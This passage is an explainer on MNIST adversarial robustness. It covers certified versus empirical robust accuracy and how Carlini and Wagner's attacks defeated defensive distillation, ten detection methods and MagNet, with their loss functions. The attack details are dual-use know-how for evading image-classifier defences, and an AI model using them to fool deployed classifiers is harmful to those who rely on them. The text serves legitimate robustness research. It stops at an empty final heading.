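# Certified robust accuracy and empirical defences on MNIST under l2 perturbations

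## MNIST, the l2 distance, and what attacks and proofs measure

Certified robust accuracy measures how well an image classifier resists deliberate changes to its input. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change to the image within a stated distance can alter the label. The older way to judge a classifier is to attack it and count the failures. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a neural network with near-perfect accuracy can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice, and many groups have proposed defences. The only evidence for an empirical defence is that the attacks tried against it have failed, and such defences have a poor record. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a defence works against known attacks and then weakens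 under stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

Much of the work on both attacks and proofs has used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and has measured the change to an image by its l2 distance from the original.

### The images, the classifier and the attacker

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels with a label from 0 to 9. Census Bureau employees wrote half of the test digits and high-school students wrote the other half. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the rest, so a study that tests only the first few hundred to save computing time draws all of them from the easier half.

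A classifier takes an image's 784 pixel values and computes a score for each of the ten digits. Its answer is the digit with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the second highest. If an image gets 9.1 for "7", 6.4 for "1" and less for every other digit, the margin is 2.7. The answer can change only where the margin falls to zero. How far the image has to move before that happens also depends on how fast the scores change with the pixels, so a large margin alone does not guarantee robustness.

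An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is close to an image the classifier gets right. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, make the usual assumption of a white-box attacker, who has complete access to the network, including its architecture and all its parameters. They call this assumption conservative but realistic, since an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack it, and use the result against the original. A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because it covers every input within its radius.

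### How big is an l2 distance of 1.5?

The l2 distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( (x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′₇₈₄ − x₇₈₄)² )

The MNIST files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but robustness researchers mostly rescale them to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, changing one pixel from black to white gives an l2 distance of 1.0. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 2.8, because the square root of 784 is 28. A radius of 1.5 is often used on MNIST. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 0.054, or about 14 grey levels out of 255. Concentrated on a few pixels, it can flip two from black to white (1.41) but not three (1.73), or it can move nine pixels by half the range.

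Two other distances appear in the same papers. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. The l0 distance is the number of changed pixels, however much each one changes. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested the same models at l2 1.5, l-infinity 0.3 and l0 12. These budgets are very different when measured in l2. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 moves the image by 8.4, and completely flipping 12 pixels moves it by about 3.5. A proof for one distance also gives a much weaker guarantee for another. A proof that covers l2 distance 1.5 covers l-infinity changes only up to 0.054, and a proof for l-infinity 0.3 covers l2 changes only up to 0.3. Carlini and Wagner do not say which distance is best, and consider none of them a perfect match for what people see as similar.

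### Two inequalities

The minimal adversarial distance of an image is the l2 distance from it to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Attacks that target one chosen wrong digit therefore tend to find larger distances than attacks that accept any of the nine wrong digits.

Robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images for which the classifier assigns the correct label to the image and to every point within that distance of it. At radius zero, it is ordinary accuracy. At any useful radius, its exact value is usually unknown, and the numbers in papers are upper or lower bounds on it.

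To see why, take an image x and write r(x) for its minimal adversarial distance. Suppose someone has proved a certified radius c(x), and suppose an attack has found a differently labelled input at distance a(x). The certificate means that every input within c(x) gets the same label as x, so the nearest differently labelled input cannot lie inside that radius, and c(x) ≤ r(x). The attack's output is itself a differently labelled input and cannot be nearer than the nearest one, so r(x) ≤ a(x). Hence:

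certified radius ≤ minimal adversarial distance ≤ distance found by any attack

Now fix a radius and count images. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least that large. Every one of them also counts towards robust accuracy, because the proof has settled the matter. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the classifier still gets right after a given set of attacks has looked for adversarial examples within the radius. Every image that counts towards robust accuracy counts here as well, since there is nothing within the radius for an attack to find. So:

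certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Neither inequality depends on the kind of network, the attacker's search method or how the certificate was produced, whether from a bound on how fast the scores can change or from a vote over noisy copies of the image. (A certificate based on voting has a small stated chance of error, and so does any inequality that relies on it.) Both inequalities do require that the proof be correct and that the attack and proof concern the same classifier, images and distance. An attacker has to return a valid image, with pixels between 0 and 1, while many certificates cover every point in the surrounding space. Both inequalities still hold in that case, because the proof covers more than it needs to.

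Attacks and proofs can both miss the true minimal distance by a wide margin. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) has one of the few l2 cases on MNIST where the true distance is known. It computes the exact minimal distance for 128 images, using networks with just 70 and 40 hidden units that only tell 1s from 7s. The exact distances average 1.555 on the 70-unit network and 1.607 on the 40-unit network, and a fast proof method certifies 1.289 and 1.319. The fast proofs therefore recover a little over four fifths of the true distance, in about a hundredth of a second per image. The Carlini and Wagner attack was less accurate. In the paper's comparison, the exact distances average 31.6% less than those the attack found, so the attack overstated the distance by nearly half.

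Running several attacks and keeping the closest adversarial example for each image can reduce that error considerably. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) pooled six attacks and random noise, and on MNIST the pool overestimated the exact distance by about 4% on average. However, they measured l-infinity distance on small networks, and they warn that the figure may not carry over to other defended models. A defence that makes the network's gradients useless to an attacker could easily produce a much larger error.

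For the accuracies, the clearest case comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). They took an MNIST network that its designers had trained to be easy to certify and determined, for each of the 10,000 test images, whether an adversarial example existed within an l-infinity limit of 0.1. Exact robust accuracy was 95.62%. A strong attack had given 95.89%, so it had missed adversarial examples for 27 images. The best earlier proof had certified 94.18%, which left 144 robust images without a certificate. For another of their networks, the solver ran out of time on some images, so robust accuracy is known only to lie between 69.19% and 85.64%.

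### Ten invented images

The following numbers are made up, and the classifier misreads image 10 before anyone touches it.

| Image | Certified radius | Closest attack | Status at radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | proved robust |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | proved robust |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | proved robust |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | proved robust |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | undecided |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | undecided |
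| 7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | undecided |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | broken |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | broken |
| 10 | 1.8 | none needed | wrong from the start |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%. At radius 1.5, images 1 to 4 are classified correctly and have large enough certificates, so certified robust accuracy is 40%. Images 1 to 7 are classified correctly and survived the attacks, so empirical robust accuracy is 70%. The 30-point difference comes from images 5, 6 and 7, which have no proof of robustness at this radius and no known adversarial example within it. True robust accuracy could therefore be 40, 50, 60 or 70%, and we can't tell which from the table.

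Image 10 has a large certified radius but adds nothing to certified accuracy, because it is misclassified. A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and as Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image remains so throughout the certified neighbourhood. Schott and colleagues assign a misclassified image an attack distance of 0, and a failed attack a distance of infinity. The 0 is a convention for computing accuracies, not the distance at which the predicted label changes, so it does not contradict the first inequality.

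Further work on the same classifier can only narrow the gap between the two figures. A better attack might bring image 7 down from 1.6 to 1.4, which would lower empirical robust accuracy to 60%. A tighter proof might lift image 5 from 1.3 to 1.5, which would raise certified robust accuracy to 50%. An undecided image may be fragile, or the proof method may be too loose to certify it. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, make the same point about any verifier that returns "not verified". So a classifier with 40% certified robust accuracy is not necessarily less robust than one with 70% empirical robust accuracy. Both figures also depend on the radius. At radius 1.0, the same ten images give 60% certified and 80% empirical robust accuracy.

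### Why not compute the exact distance?

Bounds are needed because the minimal adversarial distance is hard to compute. The difficulty is easiest to see in networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and finding the nearest input with a different label is a routine calculation. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or up to about a trillion for the 40-unit toy network above.

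Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They turn a logical formula into a ReLU network for which finding an adversarial example amounts to finding values that make the formula true. They prove the result first for l-infinity and then, as a corollary, for other distances, including l2. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it once, but no short check is known, in general, for the claim that none exists. Approximating the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation does not obviously help either. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves for l1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bound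 within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true size, where n is the number of neurons.

These are worst-case results about networks that someone could construct, and trained networks are often easier to verify. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) notes that for some images the exact distance takes almost no extra computation, because the label changes before any unit switches on or off. Training also has a large effect on solving time. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 units, and their solver took 3.5 seconds per image on the one trained for certification and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one. About 546 units per image might switch within the allowed changes in the adversarially trained network, against 121 in the other. Even so, exact methods can only handle small networks. In *Provable Certificates for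 Adversarial Examples*, neither exact method could finish within five minutes per image in l2 on a network with three hidden layers of 20 units. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still lists exponential running time as the obstacle for verifiers that aim to settle every case.

### Why MNIST is still in use

MNIST is no longer a useful test of ordinary accuracy. LeCun and colleagues list error rates from 12% for a linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks, or 23 wrong images out of 10,000. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, adds that people recognise essentially all of the digits. This helps robustness research, because when a slight change to a clear 7 makes a network classify it as a 3, the error comes from the network and not from an ambiguous image. Schott and colleagues argued in 2018 that MNIST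 was far from solved for robustness, since networks with close to 99% ordinary accuracy still misclassified digits after small changes that meant nothing to a person.

MNIST is also attractive because its networks can be small enough for an exact solver to finish, making it one of the few settings where anyone can check a bound against the exact value. Even on small networks, exact solving takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi used about 45,000 core-hours to compute exact distances for some 2,300 images each from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, on networks of at most about 80,000 parameters.

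Researchers have reused the 10,000 MNIST test images for decades, so classifiers may be overfitted to them. Yadav and Bottou (2019) tested this in *Cold Case* by reconstructing 50,000 further test digits that the creators of MNIST had never distributed. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from those on the original test set, but the ranking of classifiers largely held. Yadav and Bottou measured ordinary accuracy, so their result only suggests that the same is true of robust accuracy.

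Researchers still start with MNIST when they test new verifiers. Ten of the 13 networks in *FocusBranch* (2026), which certifies against l0 changes, are MNIST networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) demonstrates its method on a single handwritten 6. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) runs its certifier on all 10,000 test images. For a network with 98.4% ordinary accuracy, it reports certified robust accuracy (which it calls "verified robust accuracy") of about 95% at radius 0.3. That radius is less than a third of the distance between an image and the same image with one pixel turned from black to white.

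## The attack that broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an empirical defence that looked almost unbeatable on MNIST in 2015 and was broken within a year. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of a strong attack from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner later reran that attack and saw the same steep fall, so the measurement was sound. Their own attack succeeded on every image they tried. The defence had stopped the older attack's search from working, but adversarial examples still existed, only slightly further from the original images than before.

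### Training a second network on the first one's probabilities

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with a function known as the softmax. The softmax can include a temperature T, which divides every score first. If z₁ to z₁₀ are the ten scores, the probability of digit i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / ( exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z₁₀/T) )

Ordinary classifiers use T = 1. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, until each digit's is close to 0.1. This never changes the classifier's answer, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the highest one highest.

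Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for robustness instead. It has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the images and their labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
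3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, again at temperature T, with the soft labels in place of the original ones.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to help. First, soft labels encode which digits resemble each other, so training on them should discourage overconfident predictions between the training images. Second, they derived a formula for how fast the probabilities change with the pixels. For fixed scores, the formula contains a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature makes the network less sensitive. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after step 4, though they called that an intuition that needed further analysis.

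The test of the defence used 100 MNIST test images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, for a total of 900 attempts. The attack uses gradients to rank the pixels by influence and sets the most influential ones to full intensity, changing at most 112 pixels, a seventh of the image. The famous figures therefore apply to a limit on the number of changed pixels, not on l2 distance. On the undefended network, 863 attempts succeeded. On distilled networks, the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45%, or about four attempts, at T = 100. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 99.51% to 99.05% at T = 20.

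A second attack seemed to confirm the result. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With shifts of 0.3, defensive distillation cut the attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The original paper warned that other attacks might still work, but it also said that an attacker who knew about the defence had no clear way to exploit that knowledge.

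### What happens to the scores

The 1/T argument assumes that the scores stay fixed, but training changes them. The network has to produce confident probabilities even though the softmax divides its scores by 100 during training, and it can do so by making the scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner checked this by adding up the absolute values of the ten scores. The mean total was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a network distilled at T = 100. Step 4 then removes the division, so the softmax receives these larger scores at full size.

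Suppose there are only three classes, and an ordinary network gives an image the scores 5, 3 and 1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A network distilled at T = 100 that has learned the same probabilities must have scores of 500, 300 and 100. At T = 1, the second class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, and the third about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the three probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0.

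An attacker may want to know which pixels would make the second class more likely. By the chain rule, the answer depends on the derivatives of p₂ with respect to the three scores. The derivative with respect to the second class's own score is p₂(1 − p₂), which is 0.104 on the ordinary network and exactly 0 on the distilled one. The other two derivatives, −p₁p₂ and −p₂p₃, are also 0 on the distilled network. The computed gradient is therefore zero at all 784 pixels, so it gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the image.

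Multiplying every score by 100 raises the margin from 2 to 200 but does not make the classifier harder to fool. The first two classes still tie at the same images, so the minimal adversarial distance is unchanged. A real distilled network is not an exact scaled copy of an ordinary one, because it is trained on different labels. Its true distances may differ somewhat, by an amount that only a working attack or a proof can show.

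Papernot and colleagues had already recorded the vanishing gradients in their own data. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. They computed in 32-bit precision and took the vanishing gradients as evidence of a smoother model.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which four of the five inventors of defensive distillation co-wrote, uses the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient because it copies the label of the most similar training image. Distillation is a less obvious example, since the network has gradients in exact arithmetic and loses them only to rounding. This can also happen without any intended defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes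 classifiers of marks on voting papers that became so confident after ordinary training that their gradients also rounded to zero. They looked robust until the researchers changed the attack's loss.

Rounding does not explain every failed attack. One version of the pixel-ranking attack works directly on the scores, which avoids zero gradients, but it also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the attack treating all score changes as equally important. It will reject a pixel that raises the target's score by 10 if the same pixel raises another class's score by 15, even when that class's score is too low for the change to affect the answer. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes. The fast gradient sign method still fails after dividing the scores by T restores its gradients, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

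A small change to the pixel-ranking attack was enough to break defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the scores by T before the softmax, took gradients of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target digit on 96.4% of images at T = 100 and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack against distillation, so they warn that this comparison, in which the defended network looks weaker, is not entirely fair.

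### The l2 attack in full

The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoids the softmax altogether. Given an image x and a wrong digit t, the attacker wants the nearest valid image x′ that the network labels t. An optimiser cannot work with that condition directly, because a label jumps from one digit to another with nothing in between. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty f and minimise

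‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where c is a positive constant and

f(x′) = max( max{ Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t } − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ(x′) is the score of digit i before the softmax. With κ set to 0, as in the main tests, f is the highest score minus the target digit's score. If the scores are 500, 300 and 100 and the second class is the target, f is 200. Minimising f lowers the first score and raises the second, and the large scores do not weaken the gradient. Once the target's score matches the highest, f is zero and only the distance term remains, which moves the image back towards the original. The search therefore settles close to the point where the label changes.

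This also means the attack is unaffected by how distillation changes the scores. If every score is 100 times larger, dividing c by 100 gives the same expression, and the attack already searches over values of c.

The choice of penalty has a large effect even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST. When they used probabilities instead of scores in the formula above, the attack reached a randomly chosen target digit only 44% of the time, against 100% with scores. They traced the weakness of two of the other weak penalties to the constant c. The gradient averaged about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, and the search moved quickly towards the target label while giving little weight to distance.

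The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps, and clipping inside the formula can leave a pixel stuck where its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as

x′ₖ = ½ ( tanh(wₖ) + 1 )

and search over w, which can take any value. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel, and a w of 2 gives 0.98.

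If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but moves the image further than necessary. In one test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with growing distances. The best choice is usually the smallest c that works, so the attack looks for it by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In the comparison of penalties, this took 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. To reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, the attack can start from several random points near the original image. At the end, it rounds every pixel to one of the 256 grey levels and, if rounding undoes the misclassification, adjusts single pixels until the label is wrong again.

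### Distances with and without the defence

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the original architecture at T = 100 and attacked the first 1,000 MNIST test images, all from the easier half of the test set. They aimed at each of the nine wrong digits in turn. The attack succeeded every time, with these mean l2 distances:

| Target digit | Undefended network | Distilled network | Increase |
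|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest of the nine | 1.36 | 1.7 | 25% |
| Chosen at random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| Hardest of the nine | 2.60 | 2.9 | 12% |

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful at any distance, so their 100% success rate is limited evidence against the defence. With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn a 7 into an actual 3. The stronger evidence is that the distances were barely larger than on the undefended network. A companion attack gave the same result when distance was measured by the number of changed pixels, as in the defence's original evaluation. On the distilled network, this attack needed to change 36 pixels on average for the hardest digit, whereas the attack in the original evaluation was allowed 112 and almost always failed.

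Distillation seems to have added a little robustness. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also found a small increase in median distance, from about 1.68 to about 1.81, with an attack that uses only the predicted label. But the temperature probably had little to do with it. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example, while the older attack's success rate collapsed over the same range.

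The choice of attack affects the measured distance more than the defence does. DeepFool, an earlier l2 attack, repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On the undefended network, it needed a mean distance of 2.11, while the new attack needed 1.36. A researcher who measured the undefended network with DeepFool and the distilled one with the new attack would conclude that distillation had made the classifier easier to fool.

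The effect on empirical robust accuracy can be larger still. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) trained an undefended network of the same design and attacked the same 1,000 images. At radius 1.5, its empirical robust accuracy was 81.8% under DeepFool and 42.1% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. DeepFool found no adversarial example at any distance for about a quarter of the images, and those images count as robust.

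### The transfer test

An attacker can also get around masked gradients by building adversarial examples on a different network. These examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools another trained for the same task. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* uses this against distilled MNIST networks by running the fast gradient sign method on an undefended substitute. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every temperature tried (5, 10 and 100), although the same method failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that a defence is open to this kind of attack if it hides gradients but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

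Carlini and Wagner used transfer as a test for new defences. The test uses the constant κ in their penalty, which they had left at 0. A positive κ makes the search continue until the target digit's score exceeds every other score by κ. The first network then misclassifies the image with high confidence, and a confident error should be more likely to transfer to a second network. They first tried this with two undefended networks, each trained on half of the MNIST training data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% at κ = 40.

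The transfer test can expose gradient masking even when a defence blocks gradients completely. It is a poor way to measure distance, because a larger κ requires a larger change to the image. A failure to transfer does not prove that the defended network is robust, since that network may have adversarial examples that the first network lacks.

### Closer examples may exist

The distances in the table above are only upper bounds, because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum and the attack's output doesn't show whether it has. On Rony and colleagues' undefended network, the Carlini and Wagner attack averaged 1.396. Taking the closest result from three attacks for each image lowered the average to 1.378, so closer examples existed for some images.

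Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distances the attack found with proven minimums. They had to use a very small MNIST network, with three layers of 24 units, and they measured l-infinity and l1 distance instead of l2. In the l-infinity cases where their solver finished, the attack's distance was about 12% above the minimum on average. In many of them, though, the minimum was 30 or 40% below the attack's distance. Random restarts helped little. Gradient descent found the closest example when it started a small step towards it from the original image, but an attacker doesn't know that direction.

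If the attack's l2 error were as large here as on the toy networks in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, it would exceed the whole 25% gain from distillation. The gain is probably real, since two quite different attacks found one, but it is a difference between two upper bounds and could shrink or grow under a better attack. The original claim fails regardless of this uncertainty, because the attacks produced thousands of adversarial examples within the allowed change.

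Papernot and McDaniel, two of the inventors of defensive distillation, acknowledge in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers can evade the defence, and they name gradient masking as a cause. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an eleventh class for suspicious inputs. They tested it for masking with transferred examples, but they judged formal proofs infeasible for networks of this kind, so their evidence for it was again that attacks had failed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the old figures in its description of the method, calling the fall from 95% to under 0.5% a "remarkable improvement" and crediting it to gradients 10³⁰ times smaller.

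## Attacks written for detectors, autoencoders and generative filters

Defensive distillation changes how a network learns but still produces one ordinary network. Many later defences for MNIST add a second component, either a detector that rejects images that look unnatural or a filter that tries to undo any adversarial change before the image reaches the classifier. The attacker's altered image must then get past the detector as well as fool the classifier, or still fool the classifier after filtering.

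Inventors of such defences often tested them with adversarial examples built for the undefended classifier. Attacks that accounted for the added detector, autoencoder or filter almost always succeeded, although on MNIST some needed a noticeably larger change to the image.

### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector (the white-box case). A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has to train a substitute.

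All the tests used Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, aimed at a chosen wrong digit. Its mean l2 distance on the undefended MNIST network was 2.05. The distances below are for a perfect-knowledge attacker.

| Detection method | Result on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | mean distance 2.26 |
| Second network that inspects the image | mean distance 2.31 |
| Second network that inspects the classifier's inner layers | proposed for CIFAR-10 only |
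| Unusual weight on the image's minor principal components | evaded by leaving those components alone |
| Classifier restricted to the leading principal components | less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | rejects 92% of natural images |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | cannot tell 100 adversarial images from natural ones |
| Kernel density estimation | mean distance 3.81 |
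| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | mean distance 3.68 |
| Blurring over 3 by 3 squares | no increase in distance |

The detectors that were themselves neural networks did very well against an attacker who ignored them. After training on examples from the l2 attack, the version with an eleventh class caught 98.5% of new ones. But an eleven-class network is still a classifier, so Carlini and Wagner simply attacked that network, and the mean distance rose by only 10%. Where the detector was a separate network, they merged it with the classifier by adding an eleventh score:

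Z₁₁(x) = ( D(x) + 1 ) · max Zᵢ(x)

Here Zᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for digit i, and D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. If the best digit score is positive, a positive D(x) makes the eleventh score the highest. An image that the merged function classifies as a digit has therefore passed the detector, and the l2 attack can treat the classifier and detector as one network.

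Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped very little. Carlini and Wagner trained two eleven-class networks on separate halves of the training data and built adversarial examples on one of them. The other misclassified 98% of these, at a mean distance of 5.3. The same experiment without a detector also gave 98%, at a distance of 5.1, so nearly all of the extra distance was what is usually needed for examples to transfer between networks.

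Detectors based on principal components show that results on MNIST can easily mislead. Principal components are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial examples put unusual weight on the last components, which a detector can pick up. This happens because every digit has a blank border around it. Border pixels are almost always zero in natural images, so the last components consist mostly of these pixels, and the standard attack leaves faint grey marks on them. An attacker who leaves those components unchanged escapes detection, and the difference between natural and adversarial images disappears on CIFAR-10, which has no blank border.

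### Kernel density estimation

The most effective of the ten on MNIST was kernel density estimation. It compares an image's internal representation with those of training images that have the same label. Write h(x) for the output of the network's last hidden layer. If the network labels x as digit t, and X_t is the set of training images of that digit, the detector computes

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖₂² / σ² )

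where the sum runs over the images s in X_t and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. (The formula as Carlini and Wagner print it lacks the minus sign.) An image labelled "3" gets a high value if its representation lies among those of real 3s. The detector rejects anything below a threshold, on the theory that an adversarial 3 has the label of a 3 but an unusual representation.

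Against a perfect-knowledge attacker, the obvious response is to add a penalty for low density. Carlini and Wagner minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( f(x′) + max( −log K(x′) − ε, 0 ) )

where f is the penalty from their original l2 attack. They set ε to the median of −log K over the training images, so the new penalty vanishes when the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. The logarithm matters in practice. If an image's representation is 10σ away from every training example, K is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and gives an optimiser almost nothing to follow, while −log K is a manageable 100.

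Carlini and Wagner's attack had two stages. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually rejected, and then used it as the starting point for the full problem. This let them choose a different constant c for each stage. To save time, they estimated the density from 100 random training images, fewer than 5% of those available.

The mean distance rose 86%, from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice the changes. The defence therefore made the known attack harder, although the attack may have missed closer examples. Secrecy again added no protection, since the attack succeeded at the same distance when the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker had only the remaining 5%.

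The detector failed on CIFAR-10 without any special attack, because 80% of the closest adversarial examples had a higher density than the original images. Carlini and Wagner suspect that the method amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which suits a dataset as simple as MNIST.

### Disagreement between random copies

Dropout, normally a training technique, randomly switches off some of a network's units. One detector leaves it on at test time, classifies each image about 30 times and measures how much the predicted probabilities vary. They should vary little for a natural image, but more for an adversarial example if it depends on units that are sometimes off. Against attacks weaker than the l2 attack, the detector caught 96% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected under 1% of natural images.

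The merged-score method failed here, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The detector computes its variation from probabilities, so the gradient's size changes too much for any single constant c to work. Carlini and Wagner therefore fixed several random copies of the network and looked for an image that all of them would label with the target digit, rather than minimising the variation directly. If enough copies agree, the variation is also small.

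This attack succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 3.68. Carlini and Wagner call that the largest increase among the ten detectors, though they report a higher figure for kernel density estimation. They considered dropout the only one of the ten not completely broken, mainly because it increased the required distance about fivefold on CIFAR-10, although the larger change was still invisible to a person.

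### MagNet and an attacker who lacks its parameters

MagNet combines a detector with a filter, and both use autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on digits reproduces normal digits well. If the reconstruction differs too much from the input, MagNet rejects the image. Otherwise it passes the classifier the reconstruction, which should no longer contain small adversarial changes. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random as the filter.

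MagNet's inventors did not claim white-box security. They assumed an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters and knows that MagNet protects it, but does not have the parameters of the autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to this assumption. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would defeat all of them at once, by minimising

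‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ fⱼ(x′) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 )

The first sum adds a penalty for each of the 32 filters whose reconstruction is not classified as the target digit. The second adds a penalty for each reconstruction error Dⱼ above its limit τⱼ. Carlini and Wagner set stricter limits than the defender's, so their substitute detectors rejected 1% of natural images, while the defender's reject 0.1%. They also required the target digit to score higher than every other digit by a small margin. Both choices allowed for some differences between their autoencoders and the defender's.

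On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with a random wrong digit as the target, 99% of the attacks succeeded against the real MagNet. The mean distance was 2.25, 37% more than the 1.64 for the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders or the margins, and they expected that tuning would reduce the distance. The result holds under MagNet's own threat model, because the adversarial examples transferred without the attacker having the secret parameters.

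### Training with noise, and a filter that made things worse

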